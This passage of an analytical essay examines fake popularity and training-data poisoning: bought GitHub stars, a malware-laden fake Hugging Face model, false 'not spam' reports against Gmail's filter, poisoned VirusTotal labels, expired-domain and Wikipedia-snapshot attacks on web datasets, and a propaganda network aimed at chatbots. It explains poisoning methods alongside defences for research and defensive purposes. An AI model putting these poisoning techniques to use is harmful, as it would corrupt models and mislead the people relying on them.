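The suspected stars were on 26,254 repositories, but a repository can receive fake stars without having bought any. Many very popular projects had a few, and He and colleagues infer that hired accounts star famous projects in order to look normal. They therefore kept a repository only if, in at least one month, it gained more than 50 suspected fake stars and these made up more than half of its stars for that month. Suspected fakes also had to exceed 10% of all the stars it had ever received. Some invented cases show how the monthly test works:

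| Repository | Fake stars in the month | All stars in the month | Fake share | Passes the monthly test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous project that hired accounts use as camouflage | 60 | 2,000 | 3% | No |
| Small project that bought stars | 80 | 120 | 67% | Yes |
| Project that bought stars during a popular launch | 300 | 700 | 43% | No |

The launch case is a real weakness, because the genuine stars dilute whatever the project bought that month.

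The filter left 18,617 repositories, about 301,000 accounts and 3.81 million stars, or just over 1% of all stars in the record. But in July 2024, the worst month, StarScout found campaigns at 3,499 repositories, about one in six of those that gained at least 50 stars. If that is right, the base rate among newly popular repositories was far higher than the 0.5% in the earlier example of a platform's accounts, so a flag on one of them was more likely to be correct. However, the one-in-six estimate comes from StarScout's own detections and includes their errors.

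### What the deletions show

To measure how much StarScout misses, He et al. tested it on the Stargazer Ghost Network, a malware operation that other security researchers had already exposed. Buying stars and checking whether StarScout caught them would have meant paying the sellers. StarScout found 688 of the network's 847 repositories (81%) and 11,903 of its 15,672 accounts (76%). This is a good result, but all 847 repositories had more than 50 stars, and StarScout ignores smaller orders by design. The test also covered only one operation, so it is weak evidence of how StarScout would do against a more patient seller.

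Precision was harder to measure, because nobody can tell by looking whether a star is fake. As an indirect check, He and colleagues counted how many flagged repositories and accounts had disappeared from GitHub by January 2025. For comparison, they did the same for random repositories with at least 50 stars and random accounts that had starred them.

| Group | Gone, before the filter | Gone, after the filter | Gone, random comparison |
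|---|---|---|---|
| Repositories with the low-activity signature | 14.38% | 79.36% | 5.03% |
| Repositories with the lockstep signature | 82.03% | 90.70% | 5.03% |
| All flagged repositories | 70.05% | 90.42% | 5.03% |
| All flagged accounts | 18.77% | 57.07% | 3.54% |

The low-activity signature is clearly weak evidence until the filter removes the repositories that received only a few suspicious stars. The gap between 90.42% and 5.03% is far too large to be chance, but it doesn't show that 90% of the flagged repositories had bought stars, because GitHub also removes repositories for other reasons. Many of the deleted ones had names that advertised cracked software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, and He and colleagues believe that most were meant to spread malware, which GitHub would have wanted to delete regardless of who had starred it.

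A repository's survival is just as ambiguous. If a start-up bought 500 stars for a harmless product, its repository may still be online, and StarScout would seem to have flagged it by mistake. In addition, He and colleagues found malicious repositories that GitHub had stripped of their stars but left up. Account deletion is a more direct test, since StarScout is supposed to find sellers' accounts, but 43% of the flagged accounts still existed. Either StarScout is less accurate about accounts than about repositories, or GitHub puts more effort into removing malware than into removing the accounts that promote it.

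He and colleagues point out that even 99% precision would leave about 180 innocent repositories on the list, and that their evidence alone does not justify taking anything down. GitHub could check the evidence against private information such as IP addresses. The security company Socket has used the flags to warn customers whose software depends on a flagged repository, and the warnings affected 283 of two million software inventories. A false alarm there leads to an unnecessary review rather than a takedown, so the standard of proof can be lower.

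### Stars without the usual work

The flagged repositories also had plenty of stars but few issues, in which users report faults or ask for features, and few pull requests, in which they propose changes. Popular code normally attracts both. He and colleagues could link only 229 of the 18,617 repositories to installable software packages, 738 packages in all. About 70% of those packages had no other packages depending on them.

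This supports the suspicion, but less strongly than it might seem. About 84% of the flagged repositories were active for less than ten days, which left little time for anyone to propose a change. He and colleagues also give no comparison figure for ordinary packages, and many legitimate ones probably have no dependants either.

The accounts varied more. About 78% did almost nothing but star repositories. Another 15% also wrote code and created their own repositories, and when the researchers examined a sample by hand, they could not always tell whether an account belonged to a real person. Accounts with the lockstep signature stayed active for about as long as ordinary ones, so a long history on GitHub doesn't show that an account is genuine.

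AI projects are common among the flagged repositories that are still online. The researchers read 580 of these and classed 22.6% as spam or phishing. AI was the next largest category at 16.6%, including many start-ups' products and code for academic papers. Buying stars seems to have done little for such projects. A 1% rise in fake stars was associated with about 0.07% more real stars the following month, compared with 0.36% for a 1% rise in real stars. After two months, the association for fake stars turned slightly negative. The researchers warn that this does not establish causation, since an inexperienced owner might both buy stars and run a project badly.

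### Launches that resemble campaigns

A much simpler test gives less clear results. Zhang, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Adoption and Ecosystem Health*, studied 15 popular frameworks for building AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks in several steps. They checked each of about 808,000 stars for three signals:

- The account was at most seven days old when it starred the repository.
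- All five of its profile fields, such as name and location, were blank.
- The repository gained at least 50 stars in the same clock hour.

A star counted as anomalous if it had two or more signals. Three frameworks had more than 5% of their stars flagged. The last column below, calculated from the other figures, gives the number of stars that would have two or more signals by chance if the signals were independent.

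| Framework | All stars | New account | Empty profile | Burst hour | Flagged | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow | 146,655 | 39,944 | 82,335 | 2,817 | 40,547 (27.7%) | about 23,900 |
| AutoGPT | 182,405 | 4,655 | 50,399 | 110,803 | 30,655 (16.8%) | about 33,200 |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 19,699 | 257 | 4,979 | 4,624 | 1,154 (5.9%) | about 1,260 |

AutoGPT gained 111,967 stars in April 2023, when videos of it apparently doing research and planning trips on its own spread across social media. As a result, 61% of all its stars fell in burst hours. About 28% of its stars came from empty profiles, which are common on GitHub, so many stars would have both signals by chance. The test flagged slightly fewer than that. The same is true of OpenAI's kit, whose flagged stars cluster around its launch. If throwaway accounts had driven those bursts, empty profiles would probably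 have been unusually common during them. Some of the stars may still have been bought, but these figures give no particular reason to suspect it.

Langflow, by contrast, had at most 2,817 of its 40,547 flagged stars in burst hours, so nearly all the flags came from new accounts with empty profiles. New accounts often have empty profiles, because few people fill one in on the day they join. But new accounts gave an unusually large share of Langflow's stars, 27% compared with under 3% of AutoGPT's. Zhang and colleagues suggest a link to the publicity around IBM's purchase of Langflow's parent company, and say they cannot tell whether the pattern reflects real interest, coordination or both. Publicity explains the extra stars better than it explains so many new accounts, but Langflow lets people build agents with little coding, so it may well attract people who have never needed a GitHub account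 before.

The 5% cut-off does not help settle the matter. Zhang and colleagues support it with the 5.03% from StarScout's comparison group, but that figure is the share of ordinary repositories that had disappeared from GitHub, and it does not measure how many odd stars an honest repository normally has.

Activity mismatches are no better at separating hype from fraud here. LangChain, a framework with steady growth, had 41.2 code contributors for every 1,000 stars, while AutoGPT had 9.4. MetaGPT had the lowest figure, 3.9, yet fewer than 5% of its stars were flagged. AutoGPT's figure was low for an ordinary reason. People starred it and tried it, then left because it tended to get stuck in loops and use up their paid credits.

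StarScout's lockstep test is less vulnerable to this problem. If a hundred thousand people star AutoGPT in one month, they do not meet the test's condition unless groups of them also star at least nine other repositories together.

### The fake privacy filter

Hugging Face is the main site where developers share AI models and datasets. It shows each model's download and like counts, which developers use much as they use GitHub stars. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025), a paper on how to choose a model, treats downloads as a sign of adoption and likes as a sign of approval, though it recommends checking benchmark scores as well.

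In late April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text, according to The Hacker News (2026), a security news site unrelated to the programmers' forum Hacker News. A copy soon appeared under the name Open-OSS/privacy-filter. The security firm HiddenLayer exposed it in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). The copy reached first place on Hugging Face's list of trending models, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours.

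That is about 225 downloads a minute for a repository from an unknown publisher. HiddenLayer called the downloads "likely artificially inflated" in its first warning on 7 May. The speed was a good reason for suspicion, but some real demand was plausible because OpenAI's model was new, the copy had almost the same name and description, and a place at the top of the trending list attracts visitors.

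The account names are stronger evidence. HiddenLayer found that 504 of the 667 accounts that liked the repository had names made of a first name, a last name and three digits, and another 153 had names made of an adjective, a noun and four digits. Real people choose names like these too, and HiddenLayer doesn't report how common they are on the site, but it seems unlikely that 98.5% of a group of unrelated users would fit one of these two patterns. Some of the accounts also followed a user called anthfu, who had uploaded six other repositories with nearly identical malicious code on 24 April.

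This evidence concerns the likes. HiddenLayer updated its advisory on 8 May and called both the like and download counts "almost certainly" inflated, but it had no list of the people or programs behind the downloads. Someone who controls hundreds of fake accounts would probably be willing to fake downloads too, since that would be easier than faking likes. It is still unknown how many of the 244,000 downloads came from real victims.

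HiddenLayer read the repository's code and found that it was dangerous. Users who followed the instructions ran a file that first printed fake training output to look like an ordinary model loader. On Windows computers, it then downloaded and ran a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. The download and like counts could not show that the repository was dangerous, because the code would have been just as harmful with three downloads and no likes, and a start-up can buy likes for a model that works as described.

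The attacker also kept the command that started the theft on a separate website, so they could replace the malware without changing the repository. An analyst checking the repository's edit history for a suspicious late change would have found none.

The copied description probably helped too. *Learning From the Best* (2026) examined 66,909 models on Hugging Face and found that the length of a model's documentation was among the best predictors of its downloads and likes. Good documentation takes effort to write, so it is a plausible sign of a serious project, but anyone can copy another model's documentation in a minute.

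### What counts as a download

According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the site counts downloads by counting every request for certain files, by default a small settings file. This includes requests that only ask for information about the file and never fetch it, so a download doesn't necessarily mean that someone obtained the model. A company whose software checks for the model every minute would add 1,440 downloads a day. A sudden rise may therefore come from a single program, run either carelessly or to inflate the count.

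Outsiders usually cannot find out which. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* gives publishers daily download figures for their own repositories, but it counts repeat downloads by the same user separately. Publishers can pay extra for logs of individual requests, also only for their own repositories. Anyone who wants the download history of someone else's model generally has to record its public total every day.

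In *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* (2026), a thread on Hugging Face's forum, a developer reported that the all-time download totals of three popular models had fallen. Between 8 and 13 June, the total for one version of the Chinese model Qwen3.5 dropped from 19.7 million to 18.0 million, and the total for DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell by 10.4%. An all-time total should never fall, because a download can't be undone. A purge of automated downloads would explain the drop, and so would a counting error. A Hugging Face employee replied that it was a known issue and that the company was working on it, but didn't give the cause. An alarm set on these counts would have gone off for all three models, though there is no sign that anyone had manipulated the counts.

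Hugging Face itself advises researchers that download counts are less reliable for fine-grained rankings.

### Stars traded by the hundred thousand

At the end of November 2026, attackers used the two sites together. The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026) reports that the security company JFrog found 3,501 Hugging Face Spaces (app pages) that led visitors to 1,559 GitHub repositories with supposed game cheats. The accounts behind the repositories had traded about 340,000 stars among themselves, roughly 200 per repository. In the newest wave, a new repository appeared about every half minute for 11 hours, from Sunday evening to Monday morning.

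Timing evidence is rarely this clear, and the case shows why a detector needs more than one signature. The 1,559 repositories belonged to 1,557 accounts, which gave an average of nearly 220 stars each. The low-activity signature would miss accounts this active, but a lockstep search would be well suited to finding them. Account age would have given mixed results, because the GitHub accounts dated from mid-November but the Spaces belonged to 175 older accounts. Most of those were from 2025, and JFrog thinks attackers had hijacked some of them.

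Here too, someone had to open the files to learn the campaign's purpose. JFrog followed one lure, a fake tool for the game Roblox, and found a program that steals passwords. The regular schedule and shared design suggest that the other pages belong to the same operation, but do not show what each one delivers or how many people it harmed.

### Popular datasets

There does not seem to be a study of dataset repositories comparable to StarScout, which may be because the records are less detailed. GitHub shows which account gave each star and when, whereas a dataset's public download count is a single total. Likes are more promising, since HiddenLayer could examine the accounts that liked the fake privacy filter, and a researcher could look for groups of accounts that like the same datasets together.

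Dataset downloads are harder to inflate than model downloads. Hugging Face's *Datasets Download Stats* explains that the site identifies users by IP address and counts everything a user downloads from a dataset within five minutes as one download. One address can therefore add at most about 216 downloads in 18 hours, so an attacker would need more than 1,100 addresses to reach the fake privacy filter's 244,000. This method can also undercount real users, since several people in an office who share an address and download the same dataset within five minutes would count as one.

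Hugging Face also changed how it counts dataset downloads in September 2024. Until then, it counted only downloads made through its own software library and left out files fetched directly. A jump in a dataset's count that month may therefore reflect the new rule rather than new users.

Even with better detection of fake popularity, anyone choosing training data would still need to know its provenance, which is more important. Provenance is the record of where data came from and who has changed them, and a popularity count doesn't include it. A dataset with bought likes might contain good data, while a few hundred poisoned examples can go unnoticed by 100,000 genuine users. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму*, a Russian news report, describes counterfeit models on Hugging Face, and one of the most popular contained no neural network.

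Technical assurances can be worthless if their source is untrustworthy. The fake Roblox tool came with a checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents that changes if the file does. The checksum was correct, but as The Hacker News noted, this showed only that visitors had received the file being offered. For a dataset, a matching checksum from a trusted publisher would show that nobody had altered the files since the publisher computed it, but not that the data were clean at the time.

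Some dataset repositories have contained only a script that loads the data from another site. Their dates and download counts describe the script, so the data on the other site can change without affecting the dates or counts.

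## Surges of spam reports at Gmail and of malware samples at VirusTotal

Fake stars and downloads mislead people who are choosing code or a model. False spam reports can do more damage, because many spam filters train on the messages that users mark as "spam" or "not spam". A spammer with enough accounts can email those accounts and mark every message "not spam".

*Microsoft sues alleged spammer for gaming Hotmail's spam filter* (Virus Bulletin, 2010) describes an early case. The man Microsoft sued had allegedly created many Hotmail accounts and used them to move his own emails from the junk folder to the inbox. An associate of his had defended the emails by pointing out that many Hotmail users had moved them to the inbox.

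Spammers also use bots to vote "not spam" from hijacked accounts. *Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) examines four months of votes at a large web mail provider where this was happening. The paper's method, which looks for clusters of similar accounts, flagged 1.1 million accounts with a false positive rate of 0.17%, though on a large service that could still mean many wrongly flagged accounts.

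### Four attempts on Gmail's filter

In *Attacks against machine learning* (2018), Google security researcher Elie Bursztein reported at least four large malicious attempts to skew Gmail's spam filter between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. He wrote that some of the most advanced spam groups tried to shift the filter's decision boundary, which separates accepted messages from spam, by regularly reporting huge numbers of spam emails as not spam.

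Suppose a simple filter counts the suspicious features in each message, such as a hidden link or an unknown sender. It learns from users' reports what share of messages with each count are spam, and blocks messages with a given count if that share is above 50%. A spammer whose emails have three such features then files 300 false "not spam" reports.

| Suspicious features | "Spam" reports | Honest "not spam" reports | Spam share before | Spam share after |
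|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 990 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 200 | 800 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 600 | 400 | 60% (blocked) | 46% (delivered) |
| 4 | 900 | 100 | 90% (blocked) | 90% (blocked) |

The false reports make up only 7% of the data, but they move the boundary from three features to four. Every other spammer whose emails have three features benefits too. False reports have the most effect near the boundary, and the spammer would have needed 800 false reports to get emails with four features delivered. Gmail is harder to skew than the classifier in this example because it combines several classifiers with a system that tracks reputation.

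A surge of "not spam" reports can also come from honest users. If a filter update sent an airline's booking confirmations to the spam folder, thousands of travellers would click "not spam" within days. A cumulative-sum alarm on the daily count would go off just as it would for manipulation, so someone has to look at the messages and the accounts to tell the two apart. Ignoring the travellers' reports would leave the filter's mistake in place.

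Google could do that, so its judgement that the four attempts were malicious is credible. However, Bursztein does not explain how Google reached that judgement, or say whether any of the attempts got more spam into people's inboxes.

### Three safeguards

Bursztein recommends three safeguards, none of which requires anyone to notice a surge. One is to stop a small group of users or IP addresses from supplying a large share of the training data. Suppose the 300 false reports came from ten accounts and the filter accepted at most five from each. Only 50 would count, and the spam share for three features would be 57%, so the filter would still block those emails. A less strict version gives each further report from the same account less weight. If the second counted as half a report, the third as a third of one and so on, 30 reports would count as about four.

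A spammer can get around a cap by using more accounts, and 40 would be enough in the example. Bursztein notes that limits on what each account can do have helped create a busy black market in accounts and IP addresses. An attacker with the 1.1 million accounts that Ramachandran and colleagues flagged could file 5.5 million reports under the same cap.

Google can also compare a newly trained classifier with the old one before relying on it. In a "dark launch", both process the same live traffic, but only the old one's decisions take effect. In the example, the comparison would show that the new filter had started accepting emails with three suspicious features. It would not show whether this was a mistake or a correction, so someone would still have to read some of the emails. An attacker might also move the boundary gradually enough that no two consecutive versions differ much.

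A fixed test set deals with that problem better. Bursztein calls it a "golden dataset", a curated collection of known attacks and normal content that every new classifier must label accurately before launch. False reports do not change the labels in this set, so a classifier that shifted a little at a time would eventually fail the test. The test covers only the kinds of message in the set, and its curators have to add new kinds of spam without letting spammers influence the labels.

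False reports can also target honest people. In 2017, users of the forum 4chan gave CNN's app thousands of one-star ratings to lower its ranking. Bursztein therefore advises against letting feedback alone trigger a penalty. He also warns against blaming whoever seems to benefit from fake activity, because attackers have often promoted legitimate content to hide their own activity or get innocent users punished. The same caution applies to GitHub projects that received fake stars they had not bought.

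### The ransomware samples at VirusTotal

The website VirusTotal scans uploaded files with dozens of antivirus products and shares the results with security companies. Lan, Demetrio and colleagues wrote in 2026 that machine-learning malware detectors rely heavily on antivirus labels, and that platforms like VirusTotal are a trusted source of them. A wrong label on VirusTotal can therefore end up in the training data of many detectors.

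MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes the case "VirusTotal Poisoning" (AML.CS0002), dated only to 2020. Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, software that locks a victim's files and demands payment. They then found that many samples had reached VirusTotal within a short time. An outbreak would explain both observations, though a company uploading its archive could also explain the second.

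The contents of the files were more informative. The samples contained equivalent strings (the readable text inside a program), and their code was 74 to 98% similar. This similarity alone would not be strange. In *Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem* (2026), Galloway, Chang and colleagues warned that altered copies of the same programs make up a significant portion of malware datasets.

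But all the samples also had the same compile time, the date stored in a program when a developer turns source code into a file that can run. Separately built variants would normally have different times. Compile times can be forged, but the identical times suggest that someone repeatedly altered one finished program. The researchers later confirmed this when they found that someone had used a tool that automatically rewrites a program's code to make variants.

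### What the ransomware case leaves open

The tool explains how the files were made but not why someone uploaded them, and MITRE lists the actor as unknown. Criminals alter malware to get it past antivirus products, and researchers do the same to test those products. The best evidence of a purpose other than evasion or testing is that many of the variants did not work, since ransomware that cannot run makes no money. But rewriting a program automatically can break it by accident, so a failed attempt at evasion or a careless test could have produced the same files. MITRE is also inconsistent about how many were broken, describing the variants as not always executable in its summary but most of them as failing to run in its list of steps.

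The effect is just as uncertain. MITRE reports that several antivirus companies labelled the broken files as the ransomware, and concludes that the files poisoned the data used to recognise it. But it does not name the companies, count the samples, cite a reference or identify a detector that became less accurate. The labels were also not clearly wrong, because the files were altered copies of real ransomware. Poisoning is a plausible interpretation, but the published evidence does not establish it. AVID's *VirusTotal Poisoning* (2023), an entry in another database of AI vulnerabilities, repeats MITRE's description and adds no independent evidence.

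Agreement among antivirus companies is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they copy each other. KrebsOnSecurity (2015), a security news site, describes an experiment that the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky publicised in 2010. A German computer magazine created ten harmless files and told VirusTotal that Kaspersky's product had detected them as malicious. Within a week and a half, as many as 14 companies had declared them all dangerous. Galloway and colleagues warn that such shared labels can create an "illusion of consensus".

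It is hard to infer intent from uploads, because an honest test and an act of sabotage could involve the same files arriving at the same times. In 2015, Reuters reported claims by anonymous former employees that Kaspersky had gone on to trick rivals' products into flagging harmless files. Eugene Kaspersky, the company's chief executive, denied it. The head of Dr.Web, a competitor that had run a similar experiment, told KrebsOnSecurity that both companies were trying to expose copying.

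### When harmless printer software became malware

An earlier case at Microsoft provides better evidence of harm. Jia and Batchelder (2013) report in *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation* that on 7 March 2013, the company's antivirus software began to flag a Brother printer installer, an Epson service and a file utility as malware. The mistakes affected hundreds of thousands of customers, and Microsoft corrected them within eight hours. Its investigators traced them to hundreds of harmless files that had entered its automated systems a day earlier. Someone had added to these files fragments of the patterns that antivirus products use to recognise malware.

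Here investigators found the damage first and then the uploads, the reverse of the order at McAfee. An alarm based on timing would have had only a day to prevent the mistakes. It might well have missed the files, too, because there were only about 300 of them in a system built to process malware in high volumes, according to Batchelder and Jia (2013) in *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks*. About 2,000 more crafted files followed from the end of April. Even with this much evidence, Batchelder and Jia describe the attackers' goals only as "assumed".

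Microsoft responded by monitoring for anomalies in the reports from customers' computers and training its systems to recognise altered clean files. It also wanted companies that share samples to attest to where they found them. This would also help against a slow campaign, because nobody had seen the crafted files in ordinary use.

Two of the crafted files later appeared in the August test set of AV-Test, an organisation that compares antivirus products. Antivirus companies had passed samples to aggregators, which passed them to testers, so the testers were ultimately trusting the companies. Bursztein's golden dataset would have the same weakness if its curators took examples from the reports it was meant to check.

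### Uploads and rankings in 2025

In 2025, Galloway and colleagues looked for hostile uploads to VirusTotal by searching for files that contained the IP addresses of known malware-analysis systems. Malware can use these addresses to recognise that someone is examining it and shut down. They found 874 matches, 95% of which were first uploaded between March and June. VirusTotal's search covered only the previous 90 days, so nearly all the matches were bound to be recent. Determining whether such uploads had increased would require counts from earlier periods.

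These files also had a different purpose. They were designed to avoid analysis, which can leave gaps in malware data, and Galloway and colleagues do not present them as an attempt to plant false labels. Lan and colleagues demonstrated such an attack in 2026. They made small changes to harmless programs that caused antivirus products to label them malicious, and showed that the labels could poison detectors trained on them. Their research shows that the attack is possible, but not how often it happens.

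In their main experiment, Galloway and colleagues also found an innocent source of bursts. They sent 30 harmless but suspicious-looking programs to security companies and recorded every time someone ran one, for a total of 1,033 runs. One antivirus company seemed to wait about two days before passing its program on, and a burst of runs followed. An analyst who saw only the runs could mistake this ordinary sharing for a coordinated campaign.

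In the autumn of 2025, a surge in lookups distorted a ranking that other systems use to judge which websites are trustworthy. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that web domains controlled by Aisuru, a network of hundreds of thousands of hacked devices, had overtaken Amazon and Google in a list published by the internet company Cloudflare. The list ranked domains by how often devices looked them up through Cloudflare's service. In early October, Aisuru's operators had switched the devices from Google's lookup service to Cloudflare's, so part of the rise may have been existing traffic that moved. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, thought the operators were attacking the service and "maybe" trying to influence the ranking.

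### Why inspection mattered more than the surge

A surge at Gmail or VirusTotal is easier to investigate because each receives a steady stream of reports or files, so analysts have a usual level for comparison, and each keeps its records in one place. Cloudflare also had a central log, but it covered only Cloudflare's own traffic and could not show how much had moved from Google.

A stable baseline is especially useful when manipulation changes behaviour sharply. Bursztein gives an example from late 2017, when the price of bitcoin soared and people began using stolen credit cards and hijacked accounts to mine it on computers that Google rents out. Mining changed how a computer used its resources so much that Google's anomaly detector picked it up, even though nobody had expected the problem to be so large. Google could then warn customers whose machines had been hijacked.

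Even so, being able to inspect individual items probably mattered most. McAfee's researchers could compare the code of the suspicious files, and Microsoft's could find the added fragments. Neither company could have identified the cause from upload times alone. Google's staff can read an email reported as "not spam" and usually tell whether the report is false. A thumbs-up on a chatbot's answer is harder to check, because it may be sincere even if the answer is bad.

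## Wikipedia snapshots, expired domains and mass-published news sites

The open web has no central log like the ones Gmail keeps of spam reports and VirusTotal keeps of uploads. A developer who trains a model on web pages usually has each page's address, a copy of the page and the date of the copy, but knows little about who wrote the page or what it contained a month earlier.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two attacks that depend on timing. In one, an attacker takes over a web address after a dataset lists it but before someone downloads its content. In the other, an attacker edits a Wikipedia article shortly before a scheduled snapshot, so that the snapshot includes the edit before other editors undo it.

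### Addresses that change hands

Many image datasets are lists of millions of web addresses, each with a caption, because storing the images would be expensive and could raise copyright or privacy problems. Users download the images themselves, sometimes years after the list is published. If a domain's owner stops paying for it in the meantime, anyone can buy it and put different pictures at the old addresses.

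Carlini and colleagues estimated that about $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, a list of some 400 million. Earlier experiments had shown that that share can be enough to poison a model. Older lists are more exposed, with the share of images on expired domains ranging from about 0.1% in a 2023 dataset to 6.5% in one from 2010.

To check whether anyone had already done this, the researchers looked for domains that had changed owner and whose images had also changed since the dataset's release. Changed images alone are weak evidence, because about 175 million images in LAION-400M had changed within five months. In a smaller dataset, CC3M, only one of the larger domains clearly met both criteria, and its new owner was showing advertisements. A stricter image comparison added two more, but their registrations had only lapsed and their owners had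 not changed. The search of LAION-400M also found nothing malicious, but the researchers had to compare numerical summaries of the images because nobody had saved the originals.

Timing was more useful for checking whether people still downloaded these lists. The researchers bought a few expired domains for each dataset and recorded who requested the missing images. They counted a visitor as a downloader if it requested nearly all the listed images on those domains and not much else. Most of these visitors also requested the images in the order listed, which is random, so someone with another purpose would be unlikely to match it by chance. The researchers counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

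### Edits just before a snapshot

Wikipedia bars developers from crawling its live pages and offers them regular snapshots instead. Volunteers undo about half of all bad edits within five minutes, so an edit made at a random time will probably be gone before the next snapshot. But Wikipedia made the snapshots on a public schedule and copied articles in a predictable order. Carlini and colleagues could predict, to within about an hour, when a given article would be copied, and roughly a third of reverts take longer than that. They estimated that well-timed edits could have got into about 6.5% of English articles, and a median of 8.2% in the other languages they studied. They did not test this with real edits, and they expect Wikipedia's editing limits and bans to keep a real attacker well below these figures.

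Wikipedia publishes the exact time of every edit, so its records are much better than those of most websites. Even so, a bad edit in a snapshot is not suspicious in itself. Suppose vandals make 100 bad edits an hour and each survives for 2.5 hours, the average time the paper gives for detecting vandalism. A snapshot taken at any moment would then contain about 250 bad edits by chance, and ten more timed to the snapshot would not stand out.

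A better test would count the edits that are later reverted, comparing the hour before each article is copied with the hour after. Ordinary vandals ignore the snapshot schedule, so the two counts should be about equal. Counts of 160 before and 100 after would be unlikely to arise by chance. The snapshots do not record when each article was copied, so the analyst would have to estimate it, and errors of half an hour would make the difference harder to detect. The test would still miss a handful of planned edits.

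### Checksums, random order and delay

Carlini and colleagues propose defences that do not depend on anyone spotting an anomaly. For lists of addresses, the maker publishes a checksum of each original image, and the download program discards any image that no longer matches. This stops the attack completely if the list is trustworthy, but it throws away a lot of good data. Of the 3.3 million images in CC3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023 and only 1.1 million matched exactly. Most of the others had presumably changed for harmless reasons, such as resizing, which a checksum cannot distinguish from sabotage.

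Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order over a full day. An edit that survives for 2.5 hours would have only about a 10% chance of being live when its article was copied. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply trusted editors' reverts before releasing it. Editors undo about 90% of bad edits within a day, compared with 50% within five minutes, so only a fifth as many would get through. Neither change helps against an edit that nobody recognises as bad, and both work less well in languages with few moderators.

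These defences have been only partly adopted. By the time the paper's version for a 2024 security conference came out, six datasets, including LAION-400M and CC3M, had published checksums, and the most popular download tool had an option to verify them. But LAION-400M's checksums are optional, and three large datasets released after the paper's first version had none. Researchers at Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the snapshot problem, but the paper reports no change to how the snapshots are made.

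### A news network without readers

The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that copy posts in bulk from Russian state media, Telegram channels and official sites, does not need to time its publications so carefully. CheckFirst's *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (2026) reports that the network has published more than 15 million articles, none of them original, on 88 websites in 47 languages. The European Union sanctioned TigerWeb, the company behind the network, in July 2025, but the sites kept publishing.

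It is hard to tell how fast the network is growing. *Link by link* (2025), by ISD, a research institute that studies extremism and disinformation, reported just over 6 million articles in November 2025 and a rate of one every few seconds. Growing from that total to 15 million in a year would take a new article about every 3.5 seconds. But the American Sunlight Project, another research group, had estimated about three million articles a year, according to Riddle, a website on Russian politics. It is not possible to tell from the totals alone whether the network sped up a great deal or CheckFirst found many older articles.

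DFRLab's *Russia's Pravda network in numbers*, a joint investigation with CheckFirst from April 2025, found that the network's sites published around the clock, which suggests automation, and that publishing surged on days with major news, such as the arrest of Telegram's chief executive in France in August 2024. The surges are weaker evidence of manipulation, because honest news sites also publish more on such days. The investigators also seem to have found the unusual days first and then looked for events to match them, and most days have some event that would fit. The articles published during a surge were not always about the event.

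Simultaneous publication is not unusual among news sites, since hundreds of newspapers can carry the same agency report within minutes. DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) reports that in early February 2026, more than twenty of the Pravda network's sites carried an unsupported story about a phone call in which Ukraine's president supposedly described the front as catastrophic. The Pravda sites can be connected without timestamps, because many share a domain name and their pages contain tags that point to versions in other languages.

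Few people read the network's articles. Riddle reports almost no genuine traffic or social media following, and The Decoder, a technology news site, cites an estimate of fewer than 1,000 visitors a day for one of the sites. Publishing millions of articles for so few readers is an activity mismatch on a very large scale. The American Sunlight Project concluded that the articles are mainly meant for AI systems, a strategy known as "LLM grooming". That would explain the mismatch, but so would a contractor who is paid by volume, or an attempt to rank higher in search engines.

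The network also reaches people through other websites, although few read its own sites directly. ISD found 919 outside websites that had linked to the network's articles within a year, and about 80% of the 303 English-language sites it reviewed treated the article as credible. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found that Wikipedia contributors had steadily used the network's sites as sources. A developer who excluded all 88 sites from a model's training data could therefore still collect their claims from more reputable pages.

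### Training, search or hardly at all

A chatbot can pick up a false claim during training or find it through a web search while answering a question, and people have confused the two. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that leading chatbots repeated a Russian disinformation network's false claims in 33% of answers. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) refers to training data in its headline, but the NewsGuard passage it quotes refers to "retrieved data", which suggests that the chatbots found the claims through search.

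*LLMs grooming or data voids?* reports much lower figures from an April 2025 test that put 13 prompts to four chatbots, repeatedly and from two countries. Of the 416 answers, only 5% supported a false claim and 8% linked to a Pravda site. All the links came in answers to very specific questions, and none in answers to questions about widely debunked claims. The paper attributes this to data voids, which are topics that reliable sources barely cover, so searches return mostly unreliable ones. It also criticises NewsGuard for using obscure prompts, not publishing all of them, and counting answers that repeated a claim only to flag it as disinformation.

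Deliberate manipulation can create a data void, though. If a network invents a story about a laboratory in Armenia, no reliable source will have covered it, so the network's own article fills the gap.

GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) deliberately tested topics of this kind. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of the 128 relevant answers from each model. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) summarises a test in which five models gave nearly 90,000 answers to 6,000 questions. By contrast, fewer than 10% of those answers agreed with Kremlin narratives, even when the questions came from Kremlin propaganda, and the share was lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine.

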